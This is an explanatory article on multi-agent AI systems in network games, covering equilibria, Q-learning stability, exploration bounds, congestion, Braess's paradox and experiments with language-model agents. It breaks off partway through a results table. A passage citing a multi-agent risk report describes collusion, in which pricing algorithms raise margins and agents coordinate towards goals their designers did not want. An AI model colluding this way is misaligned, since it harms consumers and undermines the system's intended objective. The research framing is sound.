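# Multi-agent AI systems in network games: coordination, collusion and emergent behaviour

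## Network games, learning agents and the ways a group can fail

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs that act in a shared environment, where each one's result depends partly on what the others do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. Often only a few of the others affect any one program. For example, a routing program loses time to vehicles on the same road, and a shop's pricing program loses sales to nearby shops. Game theorists call this kind of interaction a network game. The programs in these games range from very simple learners to agents built on large language models.

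Suppose two delivery vans leave a depot every morning, each with its own routing program. The main road takes 20 minutes if one van uses it and 35 minutes if both do. The side road always takes 30. The two programs are the players, and "main" and "side" are their actions. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player has done, here the minutes saved compared with the side road. A van alone on the main road gets 10, two vans on the main road get −5 each, and a van on the side road gets 0.

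A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff while the other players' actions stay fixed. If the other van takes the main road, the best response is the side road, and vice versa. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every player is playing a best response, so no player gains by changing its strategy alone. The vans have two obvious equilibria in pure strategies (fixed actions), each with one van on each road. A third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. Suppose each program picks the main road two times in three. The other van then expects to save ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 5 = 0 minutes on the main road, the same as on the side road, so it has no reason to change. An equilibrium need not be good for any player. In this one, neither van saves any time on average, although one of them could save ten minutes every day.

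### From two players to a graph

A game with many players is hard to write down in full. Twenty players with two actions each have about a million possible combinations of actions, and a full description lists every player's payoff for each combination. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013), first presented in 2001, proposed a shorter description that consists of a graph, whose nodes are the players, and a payoff function for each player that depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. If the twenty players stand in a ring, each player's payoff table has 2³ = 8 entries, so the whole game needs 160 numbers instead of about 21 million.

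Any game fits this form if every pair of players is linked, so a graph is informative only where links are missing. A missing link rules out only a direct effect between two players. As Kearns and colleagues note, one player's action can still affect the whole graph, because its neighbours respond, then their neighbours, and so on.

Much of the theory uses a simpler version still, the pairwise or "polymatrix" network game. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2014) defines it as a graph in which every link carries its own two-player game, with one payoff table for each end. A player picks a single action and uses it against all its neighbours at once. Its payoff, in the form that Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, use, is the sum over those games:

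uᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ), where j runs over the neighbours of i.

Here aᵢ is player i's action and Aᵢⱼ is player i's payoff table for the game with neighbour j. If the players randomise, the payoff is the average weighted by the probabilities of their actions.

Suppose five vans work rounds that overlap in a ring, so that each van shares one stretch of road with each of its two neighbours. Van 1, for example, shares one stretch with van 2 and another with van 5. Each program chooses main roads or side roads for its van's whole round, and every shared stretch has the travel times given above. In one case, vans 1, 3 and 5 take main roads while vans 2 and 4 take side roads. Van 1 then gets 10 from its game with van 2 and −5 from its game with van 5, because van 5 is also on main roads. Its total payoff is 10 − 5 = 5. Adding each van's payoffs from its two games gives the other entries in the table.

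| Vans on main roads | Van 1 | Van 2 | Van 3 | Van 4 | Van 5 | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All five | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −50 |

The first row is a Nash equilibrium. Van 1 would fall from 5 to 0 by leaving the main road, and van 2, with main-road vans on both sides, would fall from 0 to −10 by joining them. The second row saves more time overall, but it is not an equilibrium, because van 1 could gain five minutes by going back to the main road, though van 5 would lose fifteen. The topology, or pattern of links, also matters. Vans on a ring of four or six could alternate between main and side roads, but on a ring of five at least one pair of neighbours always ends up on the same kind of road.

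### Who affects whom, and who can talk to whom

The links so far form the payoff network, which shows whose actions affect whose payoff. A separate graph, the communication network, shows who can send messages to whom. The two need not match. For example, two vans can block each other without a radio link between them. Papers use these terms inconsistently, and Hussain and colleagues use "communication network" for links that carry payoffs.

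Salehisadaghiani and Pavel (2017), in *A Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Graphical Games*, distinguish the graph of which players affect each other's costs from the graph of which players communicate. One motivating case is wireless transmitters that interfere with one another's signals. In their algorithm, each player estimates the action of every player that affects its costs. Pairs of players make contact at random over the communication network, average the estimates they have in common, and adjust their own actions. They prove that the algorithm reaches a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions on the costs, provided that any two players who affect each other are no more than two communication links apart. Over longer distances, information can get lost because an intermediate player keeps no estimate of the actions of players who don't affect it, and so can't pass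 those estimates on.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) shows the same separation in an experiment with language models. Four models played a Stag Hunt in which each player got 10 if all four chose stag, 3 if it chose hare, and 0 if it chose stag while anyone else chose hare. The payoff network was therefore complete, with every player affecting every other. The game also can't be written as a sum of two-player games, because one hare player lowered a stag player's payoff as much as three did. Before acting, each player sent a one-word message, and the researchers changed only who could see the messages. Either everyone saw all of them, each player saw those of its two neighbours on a ring, or, in a star, a central player saw all of them while the others saw only the central player's.

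When the prompt described these limits, all four players chose stag in 70% of rounds with full broadcast, 5% on the ring and 0% on the star. When the researchers applied the same limits without mentioning them, the figures were 100%, 100% and 80%. Lost information alone cannot explain the drop on the ring, because players who unknowingly saw two messages out of three all chose stag in every round. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that a model told about its restricted view starts to treat the players it cannot see as a risk. The comparison is slightly flawed because the "silent" prompts also left out the number of players. The gap between 70% and 100% under full broadcast suggests that the wording mattered even where nobody's view was restricted. Each figure also comes from only 20 five-round games.

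### Shared goals, opposed goals and mixtures

In a common-interest game, all players rank the possible outcomes in the same order. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, stress that similar-looking goals do not guarantee a common interest. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win have symmetric goals that conflict, but they would have a common interest if they could only win the prize together. A zero-sum game is the opposite extreme, where one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which players can gain by cooperating but also have reasons not to. In the standard example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

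In a pairwise network game, one can check this link by link. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) treats the two pure cases as mirror images. The payoffs at the two ends of a link always sum to zero if it is a zero-sum link and are always equal if it is a coordination link. The vans' links are neither, because two vans on the main road both lose, while a van alone there gains without lowering its neighbour's payoff. The game is therefore mixed-motive.

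In game theory, a team is a set of players with the same payoff. Agents that share an owner or run on the same model are not a team if each is scored on its own results. Suppose a single company runs all five vans and scores every program on the total minutes saved. The first row of the table is then no longer an equilibrium, because either van 1 or van 5 can raise everyone's score from 30 to 40 by giving way. If both give way on the same morning, however, the total drops to 20. The vans no longer have conflicting interests, but they still have to agree on which one gives way.

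### Two kinds of learner

So far, the vans have known their payoffs and calculated what to do. In most of the research, agents learn instead, usually in a repeated game, where the same players meet round after round and a strategy can depend on earlier rounds.

A reinforcement learner stores numbers and updates them. In Q-learning, the version that Hussain and colleagues analyse, the agent keeps a value Q for each action and, after a reward r, replaces it with

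(1 − α)Q + αr,

where α, the learning rate, sets how fast old experience fades. The agent then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T). The number T is the exploration rate. A high T makes the choices nearly random, and a T close to zero makes the agent pick whatever has the highest value. Suppose both of van 1's values start at 0, α is 0.1, and a morning on main roads saves 5 minutes. The value of "main" rises to 0.5. With T = 1 the van will now take main roads 62% of the time, and with T = 5 only 52%. The agent needs no idea that other vans exist. They reach it only through the rewards.

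A language-model agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly through messages or software tools. Its weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed while it plays, but its prompt, the text it receives before each choice, changes. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies repeated routing games much like the vans' problem and gives each agent a written account of past play in every round. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), the players receive only fixed instructions and a public transcript that grows as the game goes on. Adapting from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

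Developers can also let an agent's weights change with experience. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two ways of adapting, alone and together, on 109 tasks in software and simulated environments. In nearly all game experiments with language models, however, the weights stay fixed, so a model that begins a new game with an empty transcript retains nothing from the last one.

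Findings about Q-learners therefore may not hold for language-model agents, and vice versa. Hussain and colleagues can prove that Q-learners settle down because the researchers know the update rule and can set T high enough. This kind of proof doesn't apply to language-model agents, which have no stored action values. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) instead assumes that the model infers its opponents' strategies from the history, much as a Bayesian statistician would. Its argument also implies that an agent which only predicts the next move and responds to it will generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards. The Stag Hunt experiments also suggest that findings may not transfer between the two kinds of learner, since one sentence in a prompt can change what a language model does, and Q-learners have no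 prompt.

Findings about people do not necessarily apply to language models either. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) cites a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment in which changing the network did not shift cooperation among language models as it typically does among humans. Direct evidence is also recent. *NetworkGames* (2025) describes itself as the first study of language-model agents in a formal network game.

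### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate. They also list seven risk factors, such as private information and feedback loops, that can produce any of these failures.

Miscoordination is the failure of agents with the same goal to act together well, as with the two vans that both give way. Hammond and colleagues created a more serious case by training one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each convention works well among drivers who share it. Because the experimenters created the clash deliberately,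 the result shows how much damage incompatible conventions can do, but not how often they will meet.

Conflict is the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some other outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. Conflict in this sense does not require hostility. If the five vans have separate owners, and vans 1 and 5 both take main roads every day, they save 5 minutes each. They are in conflict because taking turns would save them an average of 10 minutes each without making any other van worse off.

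Hammond and colleagues define collusion as coordination among some agents that benefits them, or a goal they share, at the expense of others or of the system's intended objective. It usually occurs in markets. They cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. One study found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations. The definition does not require intent, which is hard to attribute to a pricing program. It also covers agents with a common interest that work together towards something their designers did not want.

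More capable AI may not affect the three failures in the same way. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they warn that more capable agents could worsen the outcomes of conflict and collusion, where the problem lies in the agents' goals.

Any of the three can be an emergent behaviour, which is a group pattern that nobody specified and that does not appear when one agent is tested alone. Ten agents may all crowd onto the main road only because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. This is correlated behaviour, which need not be emergent. To tell whether the agents are influencing one another, researchers have to compare them with copies that cannot observe one another.

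## When learning agents settle and when they do not

A Q-learner that acts alone has a fixed quantity to learn. Suppose one of the two delivery vans from the previous section learns, while the other doesn't and takes the main road on three days in ten. The main road then saves the learning van 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 minutes on average, so its stored value for "main" will drift towards 5.5 and stay close to it.

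If both vans learn, there is no fixed average to find. When van 1 uses the main road more often, van 2 has more bad mornings there and moves to the side road. The main road then becomes better for van 1, which uses it even more. Each program's own behaviour changes the number it is estimating. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. This is why convergence guarantees for single learners do not generally hold in groups, as Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*.

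The feedback happens to help the vans, because it pushes them onto different roads. In other games it can keep the learners moving forever.

### Cycles and chaos

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. If the first player leans towards heads, the second learns to show tails. The first then learns to show tails, the second switches to heads, and so on.

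Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that a family of learning rules called "Follow the Regularized Leader" can cycle without settling. Under these rules, each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty stops the player from committing to one action too quickly. In zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which every action has some probability, the players' strategies keep returning almost exactly to where they started. The same happens in network games in which every link is zero-sum.

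The proof combines two facts. The dynamics preserve volume, so a set of starting points can change shape but can't shrink onto an equilibrium. A certain measure of the players' distance from equilibrium also stays constant, so they can't drift away from it.

These players learn well by a common standard, regret, which is the average amount a player would have gained by using its best single strategy throughout. Their regret falls towards zero in proportion to 1/t, and in two-player zero-sum games their average behaviour also approaches an equilibrium. But their strategies never stop moving, so someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the players had settled when they had not.

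Learning agents tend to be less likely to settle when there are more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) drew payoffs at random, kept them fixed, and let the players learn with a close relative of Q-learning. When payoffs were negatively correlated, so that one player's gain tended to be another's loss, and the players had long memories, the result was often chaos. Tiny differences in the starting point then grow exponentially, which makes the long-run path unpredictable. In some three-player games with 20 actions each, the probability of a single action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰. When payoffs were positively correlated, the players settled on one of many possible rest points.

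As the number of players rose, the range of settings in which they reliably reached a unique rest point shrank, and the theory suggests that it shrinks to nothing. The evidence for large groups is mathematical because simulation soon becomes impossible, with a hundred billion payoffs needed for a game with just ten players and ten actions each. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) reports a similar pattern for Q-learning, where the exploration rate needed for a unique rest point rises with the number of players and the correlation between their payoffs.

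A better algorithm would not entirely solve the problem of agents failing to settle. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2003 proof by Hart and Mas-Colell that no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's strategy takes no account of the others' payoffs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the main multi-agent versions of Q-learning and finds that none both converges in all games and reliably learns a best response to opponents whose behaviour has stopped changing. Some algorithms converge in particular kinds of game, but may need more information. Minimax-Q, for example, converges in zero-sum games, but each agent has to observe the other's actions as well as its own reward.

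However, Sanders and colleagues assumed that every player affects every other. In a network game, most pairs of players have no direct effect on each other, and this difference matters a great deal.

### How Q-learning comes to rest

Q-learning uses one rule to update an agent's stored values and another, the Boltzmann rule, to turn them into probabilities. In the version that Hussain and colleagues analyse, each agent begins a round by calculating the expected reward r(a) of every action a, given its neighbours' current action probabilities. It then moves all its stored values towards these rewards and recalculates its strategy.

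This is an idealisation because the agents update the value of every available action, without noise, whereas a real van learns only the travel time of the road it took.

To study where this process leads, researchers replace the separate rounds with a smooth flow, the Q-learning dynamics. If x(a) is the probability of action a and r̄ is the agent's average reward, the growth rate of x(a), with b running over all the agent's actions, is

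[r(a) − r̄] + T[Σ_b x(b) ln x(b) − ln x(a)].

The first bracket makes actions grow if they earn more than average. The second makes rare actions grow and common ones shrink, and the exploration rate T sets how strong this pull towards randomness is. The agent comes to rest when the two effects cancel for every action, which happens when

x(a) = exp(r(a)/T) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/T).

If this holds for all agents at once, their strategies form a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Each agent responds to the others, as in a Nash equilibrium, but the responses are noisy, so better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. A QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium as T approaches zero, and random choice as T grows without limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) proves that every game has at least one QRE if the exploration rates are positive.

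In the two-van example, the outcome depends on T. With T = 5 there is a single QRE, in which each van takes the main road 57% of the time. The main road then saves about 1.43 minutes on average, and since exp(1.43/5) is about 1.33, the odds of "main" against "side" are 1.33 to 1, which matches the 57%. With T = 1 there are three QREs. In two of them, one van takes the main road and the other the side road almost every day. How the vans start determines which QRE they reach.

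Exploration can also stop the cycles in zero-sum games. If T is zero, the Q-learning dynamics become one of the rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed cycle forever. But *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves that Q-learning converges in zero-sum network games if every agent's T is positive, however small. Geng and colleagues explain why for a closely related learning rule. Without exploration, an action's advantage from long ago counts as much as its advantage today. Exploration makes old advantages fade, so an agent keeps a strong preference for an action only if it continues to earn more. In Matching Pennies, this makes the agents spiral in to the equilibrium instead of circling it forever.

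### How much exploration is enough

Outside zero-sum games, a small amount of exploration may not suffice. Hussain and colleagues give a condition that applies to any pairwise network game. The Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique QRE if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > ½ · σ_I · ‖G‖.

The number σ_I, the "intensity of identical interests", is the largest 2-norm among the links' joint payoff matrices. A link's matrix is the sum of the two agents' payoff tables, so each entry is their joint payoff for one pair of actions. Its 2-norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If every link is zero-sum, all the joint payoffs are zero and so is σ_I, which recovers the result that any positive T is enough. If linked agents gain and lose together, σ_I is large.

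G is the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent, which has a 1 where two agents are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. The theorem allows two ways of measuring its size:

- The ∞-norm is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. The condition with this norm holds for every pairwise network game.
- The 2-norm is the largest eigenvalue of G. It is never larger than the ∞-norm, and it can be much smaller if a few agents have many neighbours and most have few. Hussain and colleagues prove this version only for games in which every link carries the same two-player game.

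Leonte and colleagues later proved a more cautious version of the 2-norm condition, without the factor ½, so the required exploration rate is twice as high. Their proof allows two linked agents to have different payoff tables, and either agent can have either table.

The proof of the theorem uses the fact that a QRE is an exact Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each agent receives its usual payoff plus a bonus of T times the entropy, or randomness, of its strategy. The bonus grows more and more slowly as a strategy becomes more random, and this curvature holds each agent near a single best mixture. The links between agents counteract this, because a shift by one agent changes its neighbours' best mixtures, and their shifts can come back amplified. If T is larger than ½σ_I‖G‖, which is an upper limit on that amplification, only one equilibrium can exist, and the dynamics lead to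 it.

The number of agents affects whether the condition holds only if adding agents increases the norm of G, as it does when every agent affects every other agent.

### An example with 101 agents

Suppose 101 agents each choose between two actions and earn 1 for every neighbour who makes the same choice. The two payoff tables on each link then sum to 2 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so σ_I is 2, half of it is 1, and the condition becomes T > ‖G‖.

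Both norms are 2 on a ring, where every agent has two neighbours, and 100 on a complete graph, where every agent has 100. The choice of norm matters on a star, whose central agent has 100 neighbours, because the ∞-norm is 100 but the 2-norm is only √100 = 10. The lower figure is valid because every link carries the same game.

| Topology | Bound on T with the ∞-norm | Bound on T with the 2-norm | T from which the equilibrium is actually unique |
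|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Star | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Complete graph | 100 | 100 | 50 |

These are high exploration rates for the payoffs involved. At T = 2 on the ring, an agent whose two neighbours always choose the first action would choose it only 73% of the time. The same is true at T = 100 on the complete graph when all 100 neighbours choose it. On the star at T = 10, an outer agent would follow the centre only 52% of the time.

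The agents don't all need the same rate. A third condition in the theorem requires each agent's T to exceed its number of neighbours times the most that one neighbour can change the reward of any action. That maximum is 1 in this game, so on the star the outer agents can use any rate above 1, but the centre needs a rate above 100.

The last column of the table follows from a short calculation. Let an agent's lean m be the probability of its first action minus the probability of its second. The QRE formula then becomes

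m = tanh(S/2T),

where S is the sum of the neighbours' leans. Random choice, with every m equal to 0, is always a solution. On the ring, look at the agent that leans most in either direction. S can be at most twice that agent's lean, so m ≤ tanh(m/T), taking its lean as positive. But tanh(z) is smaller than z for every positive z, so if T is 1 or more, this is possible only if m = 0. Below T = 1, other solutions appear. On the star and the complete graph, similar calculations give 5 and 50.

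The theorem's bound is therefore sufficient but not tight. In this example it is twice as high as necessary, even with the better norm, because the proof uses a lower bound of only T for the curvature of the entropy bonus. With two actions, the curvature is at least 2T.

### What stability costs

In this game's unique equilibrium, all 101 agents choose at random, so each matches half its neighbours on average. Each agent therefore earns an average of 1 out of a possible 2 on the ring, and 50 out of a possible 100 on the complete graph. The agents are stable but uncoordinated, and would earn twice as much if they all chose the same action. There are two ways to do that, however, so a guarantee of a unique equilibrium rules out both.

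With less exploration, the agents on the ring do much better. At T = 0.5, if they all start with even a slight lean towards the same action, they end up choosing it 98% of the time and earn about 1.92 each. But the outcome is less predictable, because it now depends on where they started.

The learners in this game would settle even without high exploration rates. It is a potential game, meaning that a single quantity, here the total number of matching links, rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff. Several learning rules are known to converge in potential games, as Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023) note in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*. Standard models of routing are also potential games. For the 101 agents, the only benefit of high exploration is therefore a unique equilibrium, which it produces by removing the good equilibria.

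Exploration can keep agents away from a Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues calculate exactly how much an agent at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) could gain by changing its strategy. To reduce that gain, they propose a central coordinator that starts with exploration rates that satisfy the theorem, then repeatedly lowers the rate of whichever agent has the most to gain, and stops when learning no longer settles. In 500 randomly generated games on rings of 15 agents, this appeared to bring the agents closer to a Nash equilibrium.

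However, the scheme would not help the 101 agents. If all of an agent's neighbours choose at random, neither action is better than the other, so random choice is already an exact Nash equilibrium. Closeness to a Nash equilibrium is the wrong measure of success when a game has several equilibria and some are much better than others.

### Larger networks

Simulations support the theorem's main claim about topology. Hussain and colleagues ran Q-learning on games that produce cycles or chaos at low exploration rates, including a skewed version of rock-paper-scissors, and looked for the smallest T at which the agents settled. As they added agents, this threshold stayed the same on a ring, rose in proportion to the number of agents on a complete graph, and rose more slowly on a star.

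Real networks are rarely rings or stars. Leonte and colleagues extend the theory to random networks, where each pair of agents is linked with probability p. The exploration rate needed for convergence then depends mainly on the expected number of neighbours, which is p times the number of other agents. In their version of the rock-paper-scissors game with p = 0.05, an exploration rate below 2 was enough even with more than 150 agents. With p = 0.75, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents. In simulated networks of 200 agents divided into communities, sparsely linked communities settled at lower exploration rates than dense ones. The same broad pattern appeared in a game their theorem doesn't cover, in which payoffs differed from link to link.

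Leonte and colleagues suggest that designers can use this result, for example by adjusting the communication range of robots in a swarm. Adjusting the range would work only if it changed the payoff network and not just the communication network. Removing payoff links usually means changing the task, for instance by giving the robots separate areas to work in.

### Changing environments and other limits

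In all the games so far, the payoffs stay the same from round to round. Most practical problems have a state, meaning a feature of the environment that the agents' actions can change, such as the charge left in a van's battery. Leonte and colleagues leave such games to future work.

Geng and colleagues study actor-critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates the value of each action in each state and another part gradually adjusts the strategy. As in Q-learning, the agent receives a bonus for randomness, whose strength they call η. They prove that without this bonus the agents can't converge to any equilibrium in which every action has a nonzero probability. With the bonus, such an equilibrium becomes stable if η exceeds the rate at which small deviations from it would otherwise grow. This result is weaker than the theorem for network games because it guarantees convergence only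 from starting points near the equilibrium.

Their first example is a version of Matching Pennies with two states. The players swap roles between the states, and the state changes whenever the first player shows heads. When the players cared only about immediate rewards, their strategies followed closed cycles. When they gave heavy weight to the future, learning became chaotic, and changes of 0.001 in the starting probabilities led to completely different paths. With η = 0.1, all ten sampled starting points led to the equilibrium.

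The second example shows that exploration can improve the outcome as well as stabilise it. Two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 5. If either defects, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers. It has a 5% chance of recovering in each round. With weak exploration (η = 0.5), about half of the possible starting strategies led to cooperation and the rest led to defection. With η = 1.5, all of them led to cooperation. The stronger exploration weakened strong preferences for defection, so the players cooperated more often. This helped keep the environment healthy, and the future rewards of a healthy environment favoured further cooperation. Even higher values of η reduced cooperation, because they also weakened strong preferences for cooperating. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on the game.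 Both examples have only two players, so they don't show whether the topology of a larger network would matter in the same way.

The theory also leaves out much of how modern learning systems work. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that models based on smooth flows leave out features such as neural networks and experience replay, in which an agent learns again from stored past events. It says a general theory of convergence is still "elusive".

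The proofs also do not cover language-model agents, which have no stored action values to update. These agents have a temperature setting, but it controls how randomly they pick each word, whereas T spreads an agent's choices across whole actions according to their payoffs. A single action, such as writing a piece of code, may take hundreds of words, and Geng and colleagues warn that adding randomness to each word choice may disrupt a plan without making the agent more likely to try a different one.

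## Congestion: how self-interested agents slow one another down

In a congestion game, players share resources like roads, servers or radio channels that become slower or more expensive as more players use them. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and its cost is the sum of the costs of those resources. The cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Each player tries to minimise its cost, which is the same as maximising its payoff.

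In such a game, the payoff network links any two drivers who could end up on the same road, so it differs from the road map. Drivers with the same start and destination usually all affect one another, which makes the network dense. Learners generally find it hard to settle in dense payoff networks, but congestion games have a special structure that makes it easier.

### Why drivers who improve one at a time must stop

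Suppose 18 drivers travel from O to D, through either L or R. Each route has one link that costs 10 times the number of drivers on it and one that always costs 210. If 13 drivers go through L and 5 through R, those on L pay 340 each and those on R pay 260 each. A driver who switches from L to R pays 270 and saves 70. If drivers keep switching one at a time, they reach nine on each route, where everyone pays 300. Any driver who then switched would pay 310, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

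Robert Rosenthal, an economist, proved in 1973 that this process stops in every congestion game. His proof uses a potential function,

Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(nₑ)],

where nₑ is the number of drivers on road e and cₑ(k) is the cost of that road with k drivers. When a driver switches routes, each road it leaves loses the last term of its sum, and each road it joins gains a new one. The lost terms add up to what the driver used to pay, and the new terms add up to what it pays now. Φ therefore changes by exactly as much as the driver's own cost, which is 70 in the example. Because Φ falls with every improvement, the drivers can never return to an earlier arrangement. There are only finitely many arrangements, so they must eventually reach one that no driver can improve on alone.

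### What happens when everyone switches at once

The proof assumes that only one driver moves at a time. If all 13 drivers on L switch to R on the same morning because of their high cost, R ends up with 18 drivers, each with a cost of 390. If all 18 then switch for the same reason, they end up on L, and so on.

Learners that move at the same time can still settle if they take small steps. Under a rule called multiplicative weights, a driver keeps a weight for each route, multiplies it every day by exp(−η × the route's cost), and picks routes with probability proportional to their weights. Here η is the step size. Suppose all 18 drivers start with the same weights and know the expected cost of both routes. If η is below about 0.0235, each driver ends up choosing L with probability 50%. Above that, the drivers overcorrect. At η = 0.05, each driver ends up choosing L with probability 98% one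 day and R with probability 98% the next. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) cites earlier work in which this rule and a related one led to chaos in routing games.

Language-model agents have no step size, but a prompt can make them adjust more slowly. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, gave 40 agents a choice between a route that took 20 + 3f minutes with f users and one that took 40 + f. On the first day all 40 chose the first route, which took 140 minutes. After six days, 15 were using the first route and 25 the second. Both routes took 65 minutes, and nobody could gain by switching. The prompts had told the agents to be reluctant to change their habits. In a companion experiment on departure times, agents without this instruction overreacted to delays and took longer to settle, or never did. The route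 result comes from a single reported simulation.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran a similar game without the instruction. Fifty agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads. The travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so everyone would travel for 60 minutes if the agents split evenly. In one run, where agents saw only their own past travel times, the first split was 21 to 29. Two rounds later, 48 of the 50 agents were on the same road. Across ten runs, almost every agent changed roads every round, and the typical travel time was 96 minutes.

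### Braess's paradox

If the 18-driver network gains a free link from L to R, a driver can take the first link to L, cross to R, and take the last link to D, avoiding both links that cost 210. Dietrich Braess, a German mathematician, showed in 1968 that a new road like this can make every driver worse off.

A driver who has reached L can take the old road to D at a cost of 210, or cross to R and continue to D at a cost of 10 times the number of drivers on the link from R to D, which is at most 180. The shortcut has the lower cost whatever the others do, and the same reasoning applies to drivers who used to go through R. So all 18 take it, and each driver's total cost is 180 + 180 = 360, 60 more than before.

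No driver gains by leaving the shortcut. A driver who returns to the old route through L still shares the first link with the other 17, and the rest of the route adds 210, for a total cost of 390. The total is the same on the old route through R. If all the drivers agreed to ignore the shortcut, each would have a cost of 300 again, but any one of them could then cut their own cost to 190 by breaking the agreement.

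### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. With the shortcut, the equilibrium total is 18 × 360 = 6,480. The lowest possible total is 5,360, with two drivers on the shortcut and eight on each old route, so the price of anarchy is about 1.21. Without the shortcut, the price of anarchy is 1 because the even split at equilibrium also gives the lowest total cost.

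Two well-known bounds apply to every road network with linear costs, where each additional user raises a road's cost by a fixed amount:

- If there are infinitely many drivers, each too small to affect the cost of a road, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved this in 2002.
- If there are finitely many drivers who all add equally to congestion, as in the example, it is at most 5/2. Two groups of researchers proved this independently in 2005.

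The second bound has a short proof. Suppose a road has x users at equilibrium and y users in the best arrangement. At equilibrium, no driver gains by switching alone to its route in the best arrangement, where each road would then have at most x + 1 users. Adding this up over all drivers shows that the total travel time at equilibrium, C, is at most the sum over all roads of the time y drivers would spend there if the road had x + 1 users. For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². If C* is the lowest possible total, then C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C, so C ≤ (5/2)C*.

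The proof also covers learners that never converge, as long as their regret is low. It assumes only that each driver does as well on average as it would have by always taking its route in the best arrangement.

The 50 language-model agents did not meet this standard. An agent that stayed on one road would have averaged about 60 minutes, because the crowd used that road only every other day. The game's price of anarchy is 1, since an even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, yet the agents took 1.6 times as long as necessary. Michailidis and colleagues propose a measure for such cases, the "price of learning", which divides the agents' expected total cost at a given moment by the lowest possible total.

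### Language models in Braess's network

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* tested 18 agents that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in exactly these two networks for 40 rounds each. The agents knew the cost of every link. The researchers varied what each agent saw of the game's history:

- either a full transcript, including the agent's own earlier answers, or a summary of past rounds
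- either its own choices only, or also the number of agents on each route
- either its payoffs or its regrets, where the regret for a round is how much more it would have earned on the best route

The table gives the average number of agents on the shortcut. At equilibrium it would be 18.

| Choices and feedback shown | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices, payoffs | 4.7 | 10.9 |
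| Own choices, payoffs | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's choices, regrets | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own choices, regrets | 17.5 | 17.7 |

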